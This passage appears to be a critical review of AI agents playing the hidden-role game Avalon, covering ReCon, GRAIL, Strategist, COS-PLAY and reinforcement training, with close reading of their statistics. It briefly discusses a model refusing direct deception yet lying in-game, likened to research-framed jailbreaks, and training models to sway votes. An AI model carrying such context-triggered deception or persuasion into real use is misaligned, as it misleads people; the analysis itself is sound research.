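| Formulation | A private place to write before speaking |
| Imagining the listeners | An explicit check for clues to the player's role, and one model call |
| Refinement | The second draft and, in the ChatGPT games, probably all of GPT-4's contribution |

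The most informative version rewrites its speech without first imagining the listeners. It did worse than full ReCon even though it also gets a second draft, so extra drafting alone probably does not account for the whole benefit. But this does not show that the model benefits from modelling other minds, because the prompt for imagining listeners also asks whether the draft contains hints that might reveal the player's role. A plain instruction to look for such hints, with no mention of what anyone else believes, might do as well, and Wang and colleagues did not test one.

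One result from Wang and colleagues' comparison of individual speeches, described below, counts against the simplest form of the mind-modelling explanation. Among players that had only the formulation stage, those that guessed others' roles made better speeches in nearly every respect than those that did not, but they were worse at concealment. The same happened when players that had only the refinement stage imagined their listeners. Wang and colleagues conclude that perspective-taking protects secrets only when both stages are present. One possible reason is that a player who has just written down who everyone is has more to let slip, and needs a later check to catch it.

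ReCon's records would allow a more direct test. Before each speech, a player writes down how the others will interpret it, and afterwards the others write down their role guesses. An experimenter could compare the predictions with those guesses. If Merlin's predictions were no better than chance but his results still improved, the benefit would have to come from something other than accurately predicting what the Assassin thinks.

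### GPT-4 as the judge of concealment

To compare speeches instead of whole games, Wang and colleagues ran 20 games with ChatGPT. For each prompt to a good player, they generated four responses: one with full ReCon, one without refinement, one without formulation and one with chain of thought. This produced more than 2,300 responses, or about 575 sets of four. GPT-4 then compared responses to the same prompt two at a time and picked the better one on each of six qualities:

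| Quality | What GPT-4 had to judge |
|---|---|
| Concealment | Whether the player exposes information that should stay secret |
| Logic | Whether the analysis of the game is consistent and reasonable |
| Contribution | Whether the statement helps the player's team succeed |
| Persuasiveness | Whether it would influence other players' decisions |
| Information | How much useful information it provides |
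| Creativity | Whether its views and strategies are new or unusual |

GPT-4 preferred ReCon to chain of thought on all six criteria. The advantage in persuasiveness was smaller than Wang and colleagues expected. They attribute this to private thinking, which made speeches shorter and removed rousing lines such as "Let's unite!" If so, GPT-4 was favoring speeches that sounded persuasive. The comparison included no voters, so it cannot show which speech would have persuaded anyone.

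A printed example with two versions of a speech by Percival has the same problem. In the chain-of-thought version, Percival supports sending Players 2 and 3, who are the Assassin and Morgana, and agrees that one evil player on the team would be good for balance. In the ReCon version, he proposes adding a Servant. GPT-4 preferred the ReCon speech on four qualities but called the chain-of-thought speech more persuasive and more informative. It also judged the ReCon speech only "marginally safer" for concealment, but the totals count a marginal preference the same as a clear one.

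GPT-4 judged concealment, the quality that matters most for Merlin, from the final speech alone. It did so only for Merlin and Percival, because Servants have no secret knowledge to protect. For the other five qualities, it also used the private thoughts, which gives ReCon an advantage because its players write more of them.

A model judge like GPT-4 can reliably catch a Merlin who names his own role, and can check hundreds of speeches with little effort. Subtler leaks are harder to judge because they matter only if the Assassin would notice them. The printed example lists every player's true role above the two speeches. If GPT-4 saw that list, it was told who Merlin was, which the Assassin has to work out, so it may have overestimated or underestimated how obvious his role was. GPT-4 had probably also revised the ReCon speeches, and a model may rate writing in its own style more highly.

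Wang and colleagues found the verdicts "largely coherent, reasonable, and of high quality", but they report no comparison with human judges. In *InMind*, Li and colleagues make a related complaint that most tests of social reasoning score how plausible an answer looks and reveal little about how the model reached it. A better judge of concealment would know only what the Assassin knows and would estimate the probability that each good player is Merlin. The experimenter could then measure how much each speech changes those estimates. The same judge could also report how much a Servant would learn from each speech, which would help identify vague speeches that score well on concealment but say nothing useful.

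### Private thoughts and a refusal

ReCon also lets a person supervising the models read their private reasoning. In one game, the model playing the Assassin wrote privately that it should neither fully agree nor fully disagree with a proposed team, so as not to stand out. It then told the group that the two players seemed good choices but warned against hasty conclusions. A Servant could have said the same thing, so the Assassin's strategy is visible only in the private text.

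Wang and colleagues consider these thoughts trustworthy because they consistently match the player's interests. But a thought can suit the Assassin's interests without being the reason for what he says next. Editing the thought and checking whether the speech changes with it would be a stronger test.

Wang and colleagues also discuss the case mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4 refused a direct request to deceive but was deceptive when playing Avalon. They compare this to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), particularly those that present a harmful request as a research experiment. They argue that training on human feedback taught the model to avoid certain content but not the reasoning behind it. They add that GPT-4 may have been imitating evil players from games in its training data.

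The example shows that context can change GPT-4's answer, but it doesn't show that the second answer was a mistake, since Avalon permits lying. Safety training would have failed if the model, while playing, wrote text that could do harm outside the game, such as a message that a fraudster could send unchanged. A single example from a 2023 model can't show how often that happens.

Wang and colleagues also found their players' speech too formal and detailed to pass for human. When they prompted ReCon to speak more like a human, its win rate fell from 83.3% to 77.8%, and when they prompted it to think that way too, the rate fell to 70.0%. They suggest that imitating people harms performance. But with samples of 18 to 20 games, the first drop may amount to a single win, and the drop to 70.0% could also easily be due to chance.

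### Models that reason by default

In 2023, a model needed a prompt like ReCon's to think privately before it spoke. Reasoning models now do this by default. The GPT-5.1 players in Ellawela's games, for example, could reason before every action. Such models probably don't need the private place to write that ReCon provides.

It is less clear whether models that can think before speaking also consider how others will hear them. In Zhang's scenes about hidden facts, more reasoning greatly reduced leaks by Claude Sonnet 5.5 but made almost no difference to leaks of untranslated speech by the open-weight models as a group.

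In a later Avalon study, Rahimirad and colleagues ran ReCon on GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default. It did worse than DeepSeek-R1 on the good side, but it was the hardest evil team to beat, ahead of both reasoning models they tested. ReCon's prompts may therefore still have helped with concealment in 2025. However, the underlying models differed, and the game left out Merlin, so the good players had no secret to protect.

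The missing experiment would compare ReCon's prompts with a plain request to revise each speech and with no extra instructions, using the same reasoning model and the same amount of thinking each time. If ReCon did no better than plain revision in games with Merlin, its questions about what other players think would add nothing to what the model already does.

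## Tracking beliefs outside the language model

ReCon leaves every judgment about roles to the language model and changes only the questions the model has to answer. In June 2025, Rahimirad and colleagues introduced GRAIL (Graph Reasoning Agent Informed through Language), a player that instead keeps its beliefs about roles in a separate probabilistic model. The language model reads and writes the chat, and fixed rules choose teams and votes. ACL, a conference on language processing, published the work in July 2026.

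GRAIL plays only on the good side, in six-player games with four Servants, two evil players and no special roles. The quests take two, three, four, three and four players, and evil wins if the group rejects five teams in a row.

The puzzle about Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve shows why a separate model might help. The smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 gave all five players a 0.5 probability of being evil, although Eve had to be good. Those probabilities add up to 2.5, but they have to add up to two, the number of evil players. A program can enforce a rule like this every time.

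### The factor graph

A factor graph splits a large probability calculation into small parts. It has a node for each known or unknown quantity and a node for each factor, a function that scores some of those quantities together. Multiplying the factors' scores gives a score for one complete role assignment.

In GRAIL, the unknown quantities are the six roles, with rⱼ = 1 if player j is evil and 0 if not. The known quantities are the approved team for each quest, the votes for that team and whether the quest succeeded. The graph leaves out rejected teams and the number of fail cards. With the known quantities filled in, the score is

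score(r₁, …, r₆) = C(r₁, …, r₆) × ∏ⱼ [f(rⱼ | record) × p(rⱼ)].

C is 1 if r₁ + … + r₆ = 2 and 0 otherwise, so only 15 of the 64 possible combinations score above zero. The factor f estimates how likely player j is to be good or evil given the record, and p is a prior that includes evidence from the chat.

A small neural network supplies f. Rahimirad and colleagues collected 101,280 games between people from the ProAvalon website and 3,143 from another archive, AvalonLogs, all without chat, and used 80% of them for training. Far fewer games would have been enough, because the network's F1 score on held-out games was 0.59 after training on about 2,600 games and 0.61 after about 42,000. Labeling every player evil would score 0.50. People usually play Avalon with Merlin, so some of the votes in the training data probably reflect Merlin's secret knowledge, which no good player has in GRAIL's games.

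GRAIL then uses max-product inference to get a belief about each player. For player A, it finds the best-scoring role assignment in which A is evil and the best-scoring one in which A is good. The belief that A is evil is the first score divided by the sum of the two. GRAIL finds these scores by passing partial scores between the roles and the factors, which avoids listing every assignment. It stops when the beliefs settle or after 20 rounds of passing.

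Suppose that f and p together rate six players' chances of being evil as follows:

| Player | Before the two-evil constraint | Max-product belief | Ordinary probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| C, D | 0.30 each | 0.30 each | 0.26 each |
| E, F | 0.20 each | 0.20 each | 0.16 each |

The best pair is AB, and the best pair without A is BC, which scores about 29% as much. That gives A a belief of 1 / 1.29, or 0.78. The ordinary probability adds up the scores of all the pairs that include A instead of taking only the best one. The two methods rank the players in the same order, but max-product assigns more suspicion to A and B, and its beliefs add up to 2.48 instead of two. GRAIL's prompt nevertheless describes these beliefs to the language model as probabilities.

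The graph is also limited because the constraint C, the only part that links one player's role to another's, checks only the total. Applied to the five-player puzzle, an accurate f would identify Eve as good and leave the other four at 0.5, which is correct. But the graph would score Alice and Bob as an evil pair just as highly as Alice and Carol, although Alice and Bob cannot both be evil if Carol and Dave also failed a quest. If Eve had to lead a team of three, choosing Alice and Bob would guarantee an evil player on the team, while choosing Alice and Carol would give an all-good team one time in four. A rule that uses only the belief about each player can't distinguish these teams, but DeepRole, the program by Serrino and colleagues, can because it keeps a probability for every complete role assignment.

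### From chat to a prior

After new messages arrive, the language model judges whether its suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same. A fixed formula turns the answer into the prior probability that the player is evil:

| Judgment | Prior |
|---|---|
| Higher | 0.5 + β |
| Lower | 0.5 − β |
| Same | 0.5 |

Rahimirad and colleagues ask for a direction instead of a number because language models often handle numbers badly. The setting β controls how much the chat counts. It starts near zero and grows during the game. At β = 0.1, "higher" multiplies the odds that a player is evil by 1.5. If the network's estimate for a player is 0.40, "higher" would raise it to 0.50 and "lower" would reduce it to 0.31, before the constraint applies.

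The formula does not itself carry suspicion from one round to the next. If a player says something damning in the second round and nothing notable in the third, the prior returns to 0.5. The language model is given the previous belief when it makes its next judgment, so the suspicion may persist, but this is not guaranteed. Some evidence may also count twice, because the language model is prompted to consider votes that the network has already used.

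The chat does seem to speed up GRAIL's inference. In 13 five-quest games against language models, its beliefs were confident and accurate by the third round with the prior, but only by the fourth or fifth without it. How much a model adds depends on its size. When an answer of "higher" is counted as an accusation, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an F1 of 0.73 at spotting evil players from the chat. The 70-billion version had 0.60 and the 8-billion version 0.47, slightly below the 0.50 for accusing everyone. Rahimirad and colleagues therefore gave the smaller models a lower β.

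### Choosing teams and voting

As leader, GRAIL picks the players it rates least likely to be evil. It approves a team only if it puts each member's probability of being evil below 0.5, except in the first round, when it has no evidence and approves the first team.

With max-product beliefs, the belief that a player is evil is above 0.5 exactly when that player belongs to the best-scoring evil pair. GRAIL therefore approves any team that includes neither member of that pair, however low the pair's probability is. In the example above, the chance that A and B are the evil pair is only 27%, but leaving them out is still the best choice for a team of four, so the rule is reasonable there.

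The language model explains these choices to the group. It receives GRAIL's current beliefs and instructions to type like a college student, but nothing it writes changes GRAIL's own vote.

### Six-player matches

Rahimirad and colleagues matched teams of four good players against teams of two evil players and ran 20 games for each pairing. GRAIL and ReCon both ran on GPT-4.1, while DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini played with ordinary prompts. The last column is recalculated from the other four.

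| Good team | Random evil team | ReCon evil team | DeepSeek-R1 evil team | o4-mini evil team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 71.3% |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 42.5% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |

The printed averages agree with these except for o4-mini's, which appears as 0.40. The correct figure rounds to 0.38.

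GRAIL won 60 of its 80 games and DeepSeek-R1 won 57. GRAIL's true win rate could therefore be anywhere from about 10 percentage points below DeepSeek-R1's to 17 points above it, and confirming a gap this small would take more than 2,000 games per team. GRAIL's lead over ReCon and o4-mini is much too large to be luck, but ReCon's lead of four games in 80 over o4-mini could easily be chance. The result in any single cell is even less certain, because a team that wins 10 of 20 games could have a true win rate anywhere from 30% to 70%.

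The random team is a poor baseline. It lost all 20 games even against a random evil team, which suggests that its good players were also playing fail cards.

ReCon was much stronger on the evil side. Against the four non-random good teams, evil won 75% of games with ReCon, 46% with DeepSeek-R1 and 36% with o4-mini. This may be due to ReCon's prompts or to its base model, GPT-4.1, which no evil team used without those prompts. The prompts for the two reasoning models also included an instruction to evil players that their "default choice should be to fail the mission", which discourages them from letting early missions succeed and gives the good side more evidence. ReCon's evil players may have been freer to let missions succeed.

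### Voting as a block

A team of four GRAIL players has an advantage besides accurate beliefs. All four put the same public record through the same network, so they reach similar conclusions and tend to vote together. To find out whether GRAIL needs teammates that think alike, Rahimirad and colleagues mixed GRAIL and ReCon players on the good side:

| Good team | Wins in 20 against ReCon | Wins in 20 against o4-mini |
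|---|---|---|
| 4 ReCon | 3 | 5 |
| 1 GRAIL, 3 ReCon | 4 | 5 |
| 2 GRAIL, 2 ReCon | 4 | 13 |
| 3 GRAIL, 1 ReCon | 8 | 18 |
| 4 GRAIL | 9 | 18 |

They conclude that GRAIL players correct or prevent other players' mistakes. The voting rules help explain how. A team needs four of the six votes, so the two evil players and two trusting ReCon players can approve any team. With three GRAIL players, the others have only three votes and can't approve a team that all three GRAIL players oppose. A fourth GRAIL player adds almost nothing. One GRAIL player alone also made no clear difference, so the team's win rate is weak evidence of what each player contributes.

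Rahimirad and colleagues also scored every vote as a prediction of whether the team contained an evil player. GRAIL's votes had the highest F1 scores, especially late in the game, while o4-mini and ReCon got worse in the fifth round. These scores reflect beliefs more directly for GRAIL than for the others because GRAIL's rule ties its vote to its belief. A language model may approve a team it considers suspicious to avoid a fifth rejection or an argument.

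### Smaller models

GRAIL's main practical claim is that it works with small, cheap models. Rahimirad and colleagues tested this with three sizes of Llama 3.1, which does not reason by default, and also removed parts of GRAIL. Each version played 40 games as good:

| Version | Llama 405B | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRAIL | 98% | 72% | 78% |
| Graph without the chat prior | 60% | 60% | 62% |
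| Chat prior without the graph | 42% | 18% | 2% |
| Language model playing alone | 10% | 35% | 0% |

The graph provides most of the benefit for the smaller models. Without evidence from the chat, agents using the graph won about 60% of games whatever the size of the language model. This is expected, since the model then only writes messages that its GRAIL teammates ignore. Rahimirad and colleagues state that this version won 75% with the 8B model, but their chart shows 62%, or 25 of 40 games.

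Adding the chat clearly helped the 405B model, which won 39 games instead of 24. The other two models won five and six more games, which could be luck. With the 70B model, the chat lowered the F1 score of GRAIL's beliefs from 0.79 to 0.75, although the win rate went up. The claim that full GRAIL is consistently better than its parts is therefore well supported only for the largest model.

In the same test, the full-size DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, did no better as part of GRAIL than alone, winning 85% of games either way. The smaller versions did improve with GRAIL, from 57% to 90% at 70B and from 35% to 65% at 8B. A strong reasoning model may not need the graph, at least in a game with only 15 possible evil pairs.

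GRAIL produced 184 output tokens per round, compared with 1,793 for o4-mini, 2,176 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3,650 for ReCon. ReCon also used about three times as much input as GRAIL because it sends several prompts per turn.

Even when a program tracks the beliefs, the language model still misstates facts when it talks. In one game, a player named Kira complained that the last quest had failed with Jane on it, when the team had been Paul and Sam. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, found errors like this in 9.2% of GRAIL's messages with the 405B Llama model and 25.4% with the 8B one. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 playing alone were 20.1% at full size and 32.6% at 8B. The judge agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 messages.

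### Fifteen sessions with people

Rahimirad and colleagues then tested GRAIL in games with people. In each of 15 sessions, two people played the evil side and a third joined three AI players on the good side. Each group played once with GRAIL and once with o4-mini, in alternating order. In total, 44 people took part, with a fourth AI player filling in for a missing person in one session. The researchers didn't tell participants until afterwards that some players were AI. They ran two groups at once so that six people were in the room, and delayed the AI players' messages to look like typing. Some participants noticed that they were playing with machines, but none could tell GRAIL from o4-mini.

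The good side won ten of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and four of 15 with o4-mini (27%). Rahimirad and colleagues report a p-value of 0.054 and a 96.7% probability that GRAIL is better. Both figures are consistent with GRAIL's side alone winning eight sessions, o4-mini's alone winning two, and five ties. In that case the p-value is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.11. The paper also gives a 1.8% probability that o4-mini is better, but this should be 3.3% if the 96.7% is right. GRAIL is probably the better teammate, though the evidence comes from the ten sessions that weren't tied.

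Rahimirad and colleagues' description of GRAIL as the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study should be read with care. One of the four players on the good side was a person, and the study had no all-human games to show how often four people on that side would have won. A 67% win rate over 15 games is compatible with a true rate between about 42% and 85%. The three GRAIL players also had enough votes to block any team. o4-mini was a weak rival, with the lowest average of the four serious teams in the earlier matches. They chose it because DeepSeek-R1, which had nearly equalled GRAIL, responded too slowly and unreliably for live play.

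After each game, participants rated the good players from 1 to 5. Only the evil players rated the human on the good side, so their ratings give the fairest comparison:

| Statement | GRAIL | o4-mini | Human good player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed to the good side's success | 3.78 | 3.03 | 3.71 |
| Made helpful suggestions or comments | 3.88 | 2.95 | 3.57 |

GRAIL scored clearly higher than o4-mini on both, though raters knew who had won, which may have influenced their judgment of who contributed. Its advantage over people is doubtful. Rahimirad and colleagues report that GRAIL's comments were significantly more helpful than a human's (p = 0.035, one-sided), but their test combines ratings from both sides and uses a lower human average, 3.30, and they do not explain the difference. The gap of 0.31 in the table above is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Some participants also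 found GRAIL's messages unpersuasive.

On the project's website, Rahimirad and colleagues note that GRAIL had trouble identifying evil human players with much certainty but identified evil AI players with high certainty. The observation comes from only four games, but it fits their view that language models are still poor at playing evil. If they are, GRAIL's win rates against AI teams overstate how well it would do against competent liars.

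### Beliefs and decisions changed together

GRAIL's success in the main comparison doesn't prove that language models lose because of wrong beliefs, since GRAIL replaces both the model's beliefs and its choices. A language model playing alone produces both itself, while GRAIL takes its beliefs from the graph and its choices from a rule. A model that correctly identified the evil players but voted for them anyway would improve just as much under GRAIL.

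The 405B Llama model won only 10% of its games on its own, fewer than the 70B version. Rahimirad and colleagues read the chat and found that its good players kept giving in to evil players who asked to join the team. The model may have believed those players, or it may have gone along with them despite doubting them.

The versions without the graph come closer to separating the two explanations, because they keep the fixed rule but take their beliefs from the language model. The 405B model won 42% of games with the rule and 10% when it made its own choices, so poor choices may well have made it lose games. But the 70B model won only 18% with the rule, down from 35% alone. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule for either model, because GRAIL's prompt also makes the model consider every player in turn, which could improve its beliefs, and then reduces each belief to one of three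 values, which could make them worse.

A useful comparison that is missing would give the language model the graph's beliefs and let it choose teams and votes itself. If the model then played as well as full GRAIL, its own beliefs had been the problem. If it kept approving teams with players the graph rated as likely evil, the problem would be how it used the graph's beliefs.

### Giving DeepRole a voice

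GRAIL never has to conceal what it knows, and its voting rule would expose Merlin. Merlin knows who is evil, so his beliefs would all be 0 or 1 and he would approve only teams with no evil members. The scripted Merlin in AvalonBench gives himself away in much the same way.

*An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance* (West and Fendt, 2025) adds speech to DeepRole, which already handles Merlin and the Assassin. The resulting program, Avalocution, uses about 100 sentence templates and no language model. Each sentence has a minimum confidence level. A player must be at least 90% sure to say "this pick has no spies" but only 30% sure to say "wow, interesting pick".

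The program calculates that confidence for every player as if the player were a Servant. It takes DeepRole's probabilities from an outsider's point of view, removes the role assignments in which the speaker is evil, and rescales the rest. Merlin's private knowledge therefore never enters his speech, much as in Zhang's most effective remedy for leaks, but this also means he can't use speech to share what he knows. He can still act on it through his team proposals and votes, which DeepRole chooses based on his role, and a careful Assassin can watch those.

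Thirty students each played three games against these players, one each as a Servant, the Assassin and Merlin. Afterwards, 87% agreed that a person could have said what the players said, and 73% agreed that these statements had influenced their own choices. Only one participant had played more than 25 games of Avalon, and the study had no silent version for comparison. West and Fendt asked for opinions, so the survey doesn't measure how well the players hid Merlin. The program also ignores whatever people say, and several participants found the game more like a logic puzzle than a social game.

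The study also shows that a separate belief tracker doesn't guarantee good play. West and Fendt call DeepRole's deductions very impressive, but they saw its good players sometimes reject a fifth team in a row, which loses them the game at once. These players would also keep voting down the right team after everyone could tell who was evil, occasionally long enough to let a bad team through.

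## Improving strategy through search and training

GRAIL uses fixed rules to choose teams and vote. Other agents improve with practice, either by having a language model rewrite their strategy or by adjusting the model's weights after each batch of games. As with GRAIL, a higher win rate doesn't show whether the agent's beliefs improved or only its choices did.

### Strategist: writing and testing strategies

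*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses search to improve strategy. A language model writes strategies, tries them out in simulated games and revises them, without any change to its weights. Three of the researchers also worked on AvalonBench. The paper was published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

For moves, the strategy is a short Python program, called a value heuristic, that looks at a state of the game and estimates each player's chance of winning from there. In state s, player i chooses the action a that maximises

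Rᵢ(s, a) + vᵢ(s′),

where s′ is the state that follows, Rᵢ is any immediate reward and vᵢ is the program's estimate for player i. Because the estimate may be poor, the agent also uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones.

For speech, the strategy is a list of questions that the model answers in private. In one example, the model names the players it suspects, gives its reasons, and drafts a remark that casts doubt on them without accusing them. These answers then go into the prompt for its public speech.

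One improvement cycle works as follows:

1. Take an existing strategy and the records of its simulated games.
2. Find the positions where the program's estimate, the search's estimate and the final result disagree most.
3. Describe those positions to the language model, ask for ideas, and add the ideas to a queue.
4. Pick one idea and one strategy, and have the model rewrite the strategy to include the idea.
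5. Test the new strategy in simulated games, with the ten best strategies playing one another in a round robin.
6. Credit the idea with any improvement.

Suppose the program estimates that the good team has a 70% chance of winning after two successful quests, but search puts it at only 40% because the Assassin usually identifies Merlin. The model might suggest lowering the estimate whenever Merlin has voted against every team with an evil member. If the revised program wins more games, that idea becomes more likely to be reused in other strategies.

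Strategist chooses ideas based on how well they have worked and how rarely they have been used. Each idea scores z + c√(ln N / n), where z is its average improvement so far, n is the number of times the model has used it, N is the total number of revisions and c sets the weight on exploration. With c = 0.1 and ten revisions, an idea used eight times with an average gain of 0.05 scores 0.10. An idea used twice with an average gain of 0.02 scores 0.13, so Strategist uses it next.

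The cycle judges value heuristics by game results and speech guides by opponents' ratings. Light and colleagues list belief updates among Strategist's features, and the questions make the model name suspects. But a guide that led the model to argue persuasively against the wrong people could still earn a good rating, so the cycle rewards accurate beliefs only indirectly.

### Strategist's results

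The table gives win rates in Avalon. ReAct prompts the model to think before each action. The first two competing methods train a neural network on simulated games, as the Go program AlphaGo does.

| Rival | Rival's win rate | Strategist's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo-style learner | 30% ± 3 | 38% ± 4 |
| DeepRole's method, retrained | 33% ± 4 | 44% ± 2 |
| ReAct | 47.5% ± 2.5 | 52.5% ± 2.5 |
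| ReCon, adapted | 38.9% ± 5.5 | 61.1% ± 5.5 |
| People | 36.7% | 33.3% |

Light and colleagues allowed the two learners only 160 simulated games, the same number as Strategist, and report that both learners improved with more. Strategist also started with the information about games already in its language model. Its faster learning from few games is an advantage, but the result does not show that it plays better than a fully trained DeepRole.

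Strategist's lead over ReAct is small enough to be chance. Its lead over ReCon is more convincing, and longer reasoning does not explain it, because the two wrote almost exactly the same amount of text per round. However, this version of ReCon was an adaptation that asked the agent to contemplate recursively, and may have lacked some of the original's steps.

Strategist also did better than simpler ways of revising a strategy, though not always by much. Its value heuristics won 59% of games (±11 points), against 55% for a method that reflects before each revision but keeps no queue of ideas. On the speech ratings, which run from −2 to 2, the starting guide scored −0.875. Strategist raised the Assassin's guide by 1.98 points and Merlin's by 0.88. The paper elsewhere labels 0.88 an Avalon win rate, but the accompanying text describes speech guides, so the figure is probably the same gain in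 ratings rather than an 88% win rate.

Ten people then played 30 six-player games, each with one person and five Strategist agents, and the people won 11. Light and colleagues call the people's and agents' win rates comparable. Their list of contributions claims that Strategist has a higher win rate than human players, but the figures show the reverse. With 30 games, the people's true win rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 54%.

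It is also unclear what Strategist's 33.3% measures. If it covered all five agents in every game, there would be 61 winning seats in total, but each game has two or four winners, so an odd total is impossible. Light and colleagues must therefore have counted in some other way, and the standard error would fit 20 wins in 60. However they counted, Strategist agents played on both sides of every game, so any person who won had their help.

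The voting records are more informative. People's votes differed by role, which gave observers a clue, but Strategist voted much the same way in every role. Light and colleagues interpret this as strategic randomisation, used especially by Merlin to hide his identity. Participants rated Strategist highly for concealment but poorly for reasoning and cooperation. An experimenter rated the human players, so the two sets of scores come from different judges. An agent that made little use of its private knowledge would also vote the same way in every role and reason poorly. Showing that Strategist hides well would require finding that its Merlin still keeps evil players off quests more often than its Servants do.

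### Skills taken from earlier games

Strategist writes one strategy for a whole game. COS-PLAY, the system in *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (April 2026), collects shorter routines, called skills, from games it has played. Each skill has a purpose, conditions for use, a plan, signs that it has succeeded or should be dropped, and a "contract" that lists the changes it should cause. In an invented example, a skill for Servants might apply after a failed quest and have the player reject any team that repeats the failed one. Its contract would be that the next approved team leaves out at least one member of the failed team.

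After each game, a second agent splits the record into segments wherever the play changed direction, such as when the situation, the reward or the player's stated intention changed. It then compares what happened in each segment with the existing skill contracts. A segment that matches a contract becomes another example of that skill. If none matches, the agent sets the segment aside until enough similar ones accumulate to form a new skill.

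A skill's contract keeps only the effects that recur. In an example from the board game Diplomacy, the agent had 28 instances of a scouting skill and dropped an effect that appeared in only five of them. The remaining contract held in 26. The agent also merges near-duplicate skills and deletes unused ones. For Avalon, it drew 16 skills from 479 segments, and one skill accounted for 125 of the segments.

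During play, the decision agent either keeps its current skill or retrieves another. It writes a short note of its intention, then chooses a move with the skill's plan in its prompt. These notes and a summary of the game can carry suspicions forward. The researchers say this makes suspicion more consistent, but for Avalon they report only how often the agent wins, so the claim remains untested.

### Win rates against GPT-5.4

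COS-PLAY runs on Qwen3-8B, which was first trained to imitate 60 games played by GPT-5.4. The model and its skill bank were then trained together over 20 rounds of 20 games. The paper describes the training opponents as GPT-5-mini in one place and as copies of COS-PLAY in another. In the final tests, COS-PLAY played against GPT-5.4 in five-player games with the usual roles.

The table shows the percentage of games won in each role. The numbers of games and the untrained model's result as Assassin are calculated from the other percentages.

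| Tested model | Merlin | Servant | Assassin | Minion | All roles | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 47.4 | 100.0 | 85.7 | 65.0 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 | 36.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 42.0 | 50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.0 | 31.8 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 50 |
| COS-PLAY | 33.3 | 23.3 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 18.8 | 18.4 | 66.7 | 42.9 | 30.0 | 80 |

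The researchers describe COS-PLAY as comparable to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, only 1% behind. It trails GPT-OSS-120B by one point, but it trails Gemini by three. The test is too small to show whether the models are comparable, because COS-PLAY's true win rate could be 20 points below Gemini's or 14 points above it. The results by role are even less reliable because they rest on so few games. Gemini's 10% win rate as Merlin is one win in ten games, and GPT-5.4's perfect record as Assassin covers six games.

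It is also unclear whether the skills helped. COS-PLAY's win rate was nine percentage points higher than the untrained model's, a difference that chance would produce about one time in five. A version with the same kind of training but no skill bank won 36.2% of its games. The researchers conclude that the key is training the player and the skill bank together, but their evidence comes mainly from their single-player games.

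GPT-5.4's own score of 65% is a doubtful standard for the other models. Each game counts toward only one role, so the tested model apparently took one seat while GPT-5.4 filled the others. When GPT-5.4 was also the tested model, all five players should have been equally skilled, and good should have won about as often whether the counted player was good or evil. Instead, good won 14 of the 27 games in which the counted player was good and one of the 13 in which the counted player was evil. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 80. One possible explanation is that the tested copy had different prompts from the rest.

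These recent win rates can't be compared with those from 2023 to measure progress, because the roles and the other players differed. GPT-3.5's 22.2% in AvalonBench came from playing a Servant among bots that ignored everything it said. COS-PLAY's 39.0% averages games played as good and evil roles, and the other players were language models that could argue, lie and be persuaded. ReCon's 83.3% came from a whole team of good players facing weak evil ones. A model could improve greatly and still score lower against better opponents. The fair comparison is to test the old model in the new games, as the researchers did with the untrained Qwen3-8B.

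### Rewarding wins and rewarding beliefs

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, tested more directly whether training changes beliefs. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model plays, receives a reward, and has its weights adjusted so that whatever earned more reward becomes more likely. Zhang and colleagues trained small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, using a method that compares each game with others in the same group:

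advantage of game g = (reward of game g − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In the first Avalon training run, one player received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. This player took every role in turn, and the others were pretrained models that never changed. Its average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, but the average over the whole run was only about 0.25.

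Learning is slow under this formula. If two games in a group of eight are wins, each win has an advantage of 1.73 and each loss −0.58. Every remark and vote in a winning game is then reinforced equally, including the mistakes, because the reward does not distinguish the ones that mattered from the rest. If the model loses all eight games, which would happen about one time in eight at a win rate of 0.23, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

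Zhang and colleagues next had the model read part of a game and name each player's side, and rewarded it directly for how many it got right. Accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.62 to 0.70 for Qwen3-4B. Calling everyone good would score 0.60 in a five-player game and 0.67 in a six-player game, so the gain for Qwen2.5-7B is substantial, but the gain for Qwen3-4B may be slight.

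Qwen2.5-7B's results by quest are better evidence. Before training, its accuracy fell from 0.58 at the first quest to 0.48 at the second and 0.41 at the third, although it had more evidence each time. After training, its accuracy was 0.71, 0.85 and 0.80. The model had evidently learned to use the game record, which had lowered its accuracy before. These results show a change only in the model's beliefs, since it made no moves in the test.

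Another experiment trained models to influence votes through speech. A model saw a proposed team and wrote one remark, and the other players voted before and after reading it. The reward depended on whether their votes moved in the intended direction. Over training, the share of votes that ended as intended rose by 10.6 to 21.3 percentage points across five models. This training can make a player more persuasive without making it any better at choosing whom to accuse.

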